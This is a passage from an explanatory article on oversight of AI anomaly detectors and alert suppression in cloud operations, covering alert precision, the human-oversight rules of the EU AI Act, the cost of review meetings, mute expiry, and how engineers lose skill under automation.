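Hindsight can make a dismissed alert look like a clearer warning than it was. Suppose the same alert fired 400 times in the past year and only one of those firings preceded an outage. Its precision is then 0.25%, so it is worth sending only if missing an outage is at least 399 times as bad as sending a false alert. The team should count the alert's harmless occurrences before blaming the engineer who dismissed it or restoring the alert.

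Tracing also can't find faults that have not yet caused an incident, such as a failed backup that nobody has needed. Random checks might, so the two remedies work best together.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classifies as high-risk (European Commission, *Article 14*). Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

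Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite problem, in which people ignore a system because it is so often wrong. It also doesn't require teams to meet regularly or review a sample of suppressed alerts, so a team could comply with the wording on overrides without knowing what its filter had hidden.

Most cloud anomaly detectors are probably outside the high-risk category. The category includes safety components of "critical digital infrastructure", and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets it. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the test requires that the system is a safety component, that its use concerns the operation of such infrastructure, and that a government has designated the organisation using it as a critical entity.

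*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, limits safety components to those whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It excludes systems that only optimise performance or make a service more efficient. In the European Commission's examples, an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, while one that manages trouble tickets or predicts network load is not. A detector that alerts engineers to slow response times is much more like the ticketing and load-prediction systems.

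The high-risk boundary is less clear for detectors that monitor physical equipment. One system that McCann FitzGerald lists as high-risk detects anomalies in an electricity grid to monitor critical functions such as shutdown. But the Commission also gives the example of a grid detector whose anomalies a human operator checks, and says it has no direct safety function. A cloud operator that uses a detector to prevent fires in its cooling or power systems would need legal advice.

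No operator has to comply with Article 14 yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendment moved the date for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules must comply by 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the December 2027 date must comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

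### Is the time well spent?

Reviews take time from people who are already short of it. Google's minimum for a single-site on-call team is eight people, so a one-hour weekly meeting takes at least eight working hours. At Google's average of six hours per incident, the meeting saves as much time as it takes if it prevents four incidents every three weeks. A quiet team may have fewer incidents than that and could meet monthly instead.

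Teams can use the same arithmetic to decide which repairs are worthwhile. In Google's example, a repair takes 120 hours and each page it prevents saves four hours, so the repair recovers the time spent on it after preventing 30 pages. For a fault that pages twice a week, that takes 15 weeks.

A reviewer who has found nothing in 500 suppressed alerts may approve the next 50 out of habit, just as a tired engineer may dismiss a page. Adding a few old alerts that turned out to be real would show whether reviewers still notice them. A team can also do as Google does and list the changes agreed on at each meeting, then check at the next one whether anyone made them. If several meetings in a row change nothing, the team should shorten the meetings or change what it samples.

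Expiry dates on mutes provide some protection even when a team skips its reviews. When a forgotten mute expires, its alerts return, which is annoying but visible. The added work is modest, since a team with 200 mutes that each last 90 days would have to reconsider about 16 a week. Engineers may renew them all without looking, so the renewal page should show how many alerts the mute hid and whether any came before an incident.

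### When reviewers lose practice

The hardest objection concerns skill. In her 1983 paper *The Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away operators' routine work but leaves them responsible for unusual situations, so they need more skill than before but get less practice. Kalache (2026) applies this argument to engineers whose AI tools handle ordinary incidents in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, and predicts that average recovery times will fall while complex incidents take much longer.

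The prediction is plausible but untested, and Kalache works for a company that sells incident-management tools and has helped develop a simulator for practising incidents. Averages could hide the effect he describes. Suppose AI cuts 95 routine incidents from 30 minutes to five, while five hard ones go from four hours to eight because engineers are out of practice. The mean duration falls from about 41 minutes to 29, even though the hard incidents last twice as long. A review should therefore report hard incidents separately.

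Reviewing other people's decisions gives only limited practice, because the reviewer has plenty of time and often knows the outcome. Kalache makes the same point about asking an AI agent to explain its diagnosis, comparing this to learning tennis by watching. A team can make reviews more demanding by showing engineers only what was known when the alert arrived and asking for a decision before revealing what happened.

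Google's remedy is regular exposure to live systems. It sizes its teams so that every engineer is on call at least once or twice a quarter, because long absences can make people overconfident or too hesitant. Its engineers also act out recent incidents in an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune, and the whole company holds an annual disaster drill. One new Google team used these exercises, along with mentoring and shadowing, to take over on-call duty for three services within three months. The company usually allows new hires three to nine months. There was no comparison team, so it is unknown how much the exercises contributed.

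Kalache points to aviation, where captains in the United States must every six months complete training or a test that includes emergencies such as engine failure during take-off. He also describes TransAsia Airways Flight 235, which crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. One engine's propeller had stopped providing thrust, and the crew misidentified the problem. Airline pilots train regularly in simulators, so practice doesn't guarantee the right response.

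A team can run a drill by deliberately causing a small fault in a test system, then checking whether the detector flags it, the filter lets the alert through and the on-call engineer acts. Engineers are more alert than usual during an announced drill, so their response is a poor guide to how they would act on an ordinary night. An unannounced drill is more realistic, but it sends a tired engineer another alert that isn't a real emergency.
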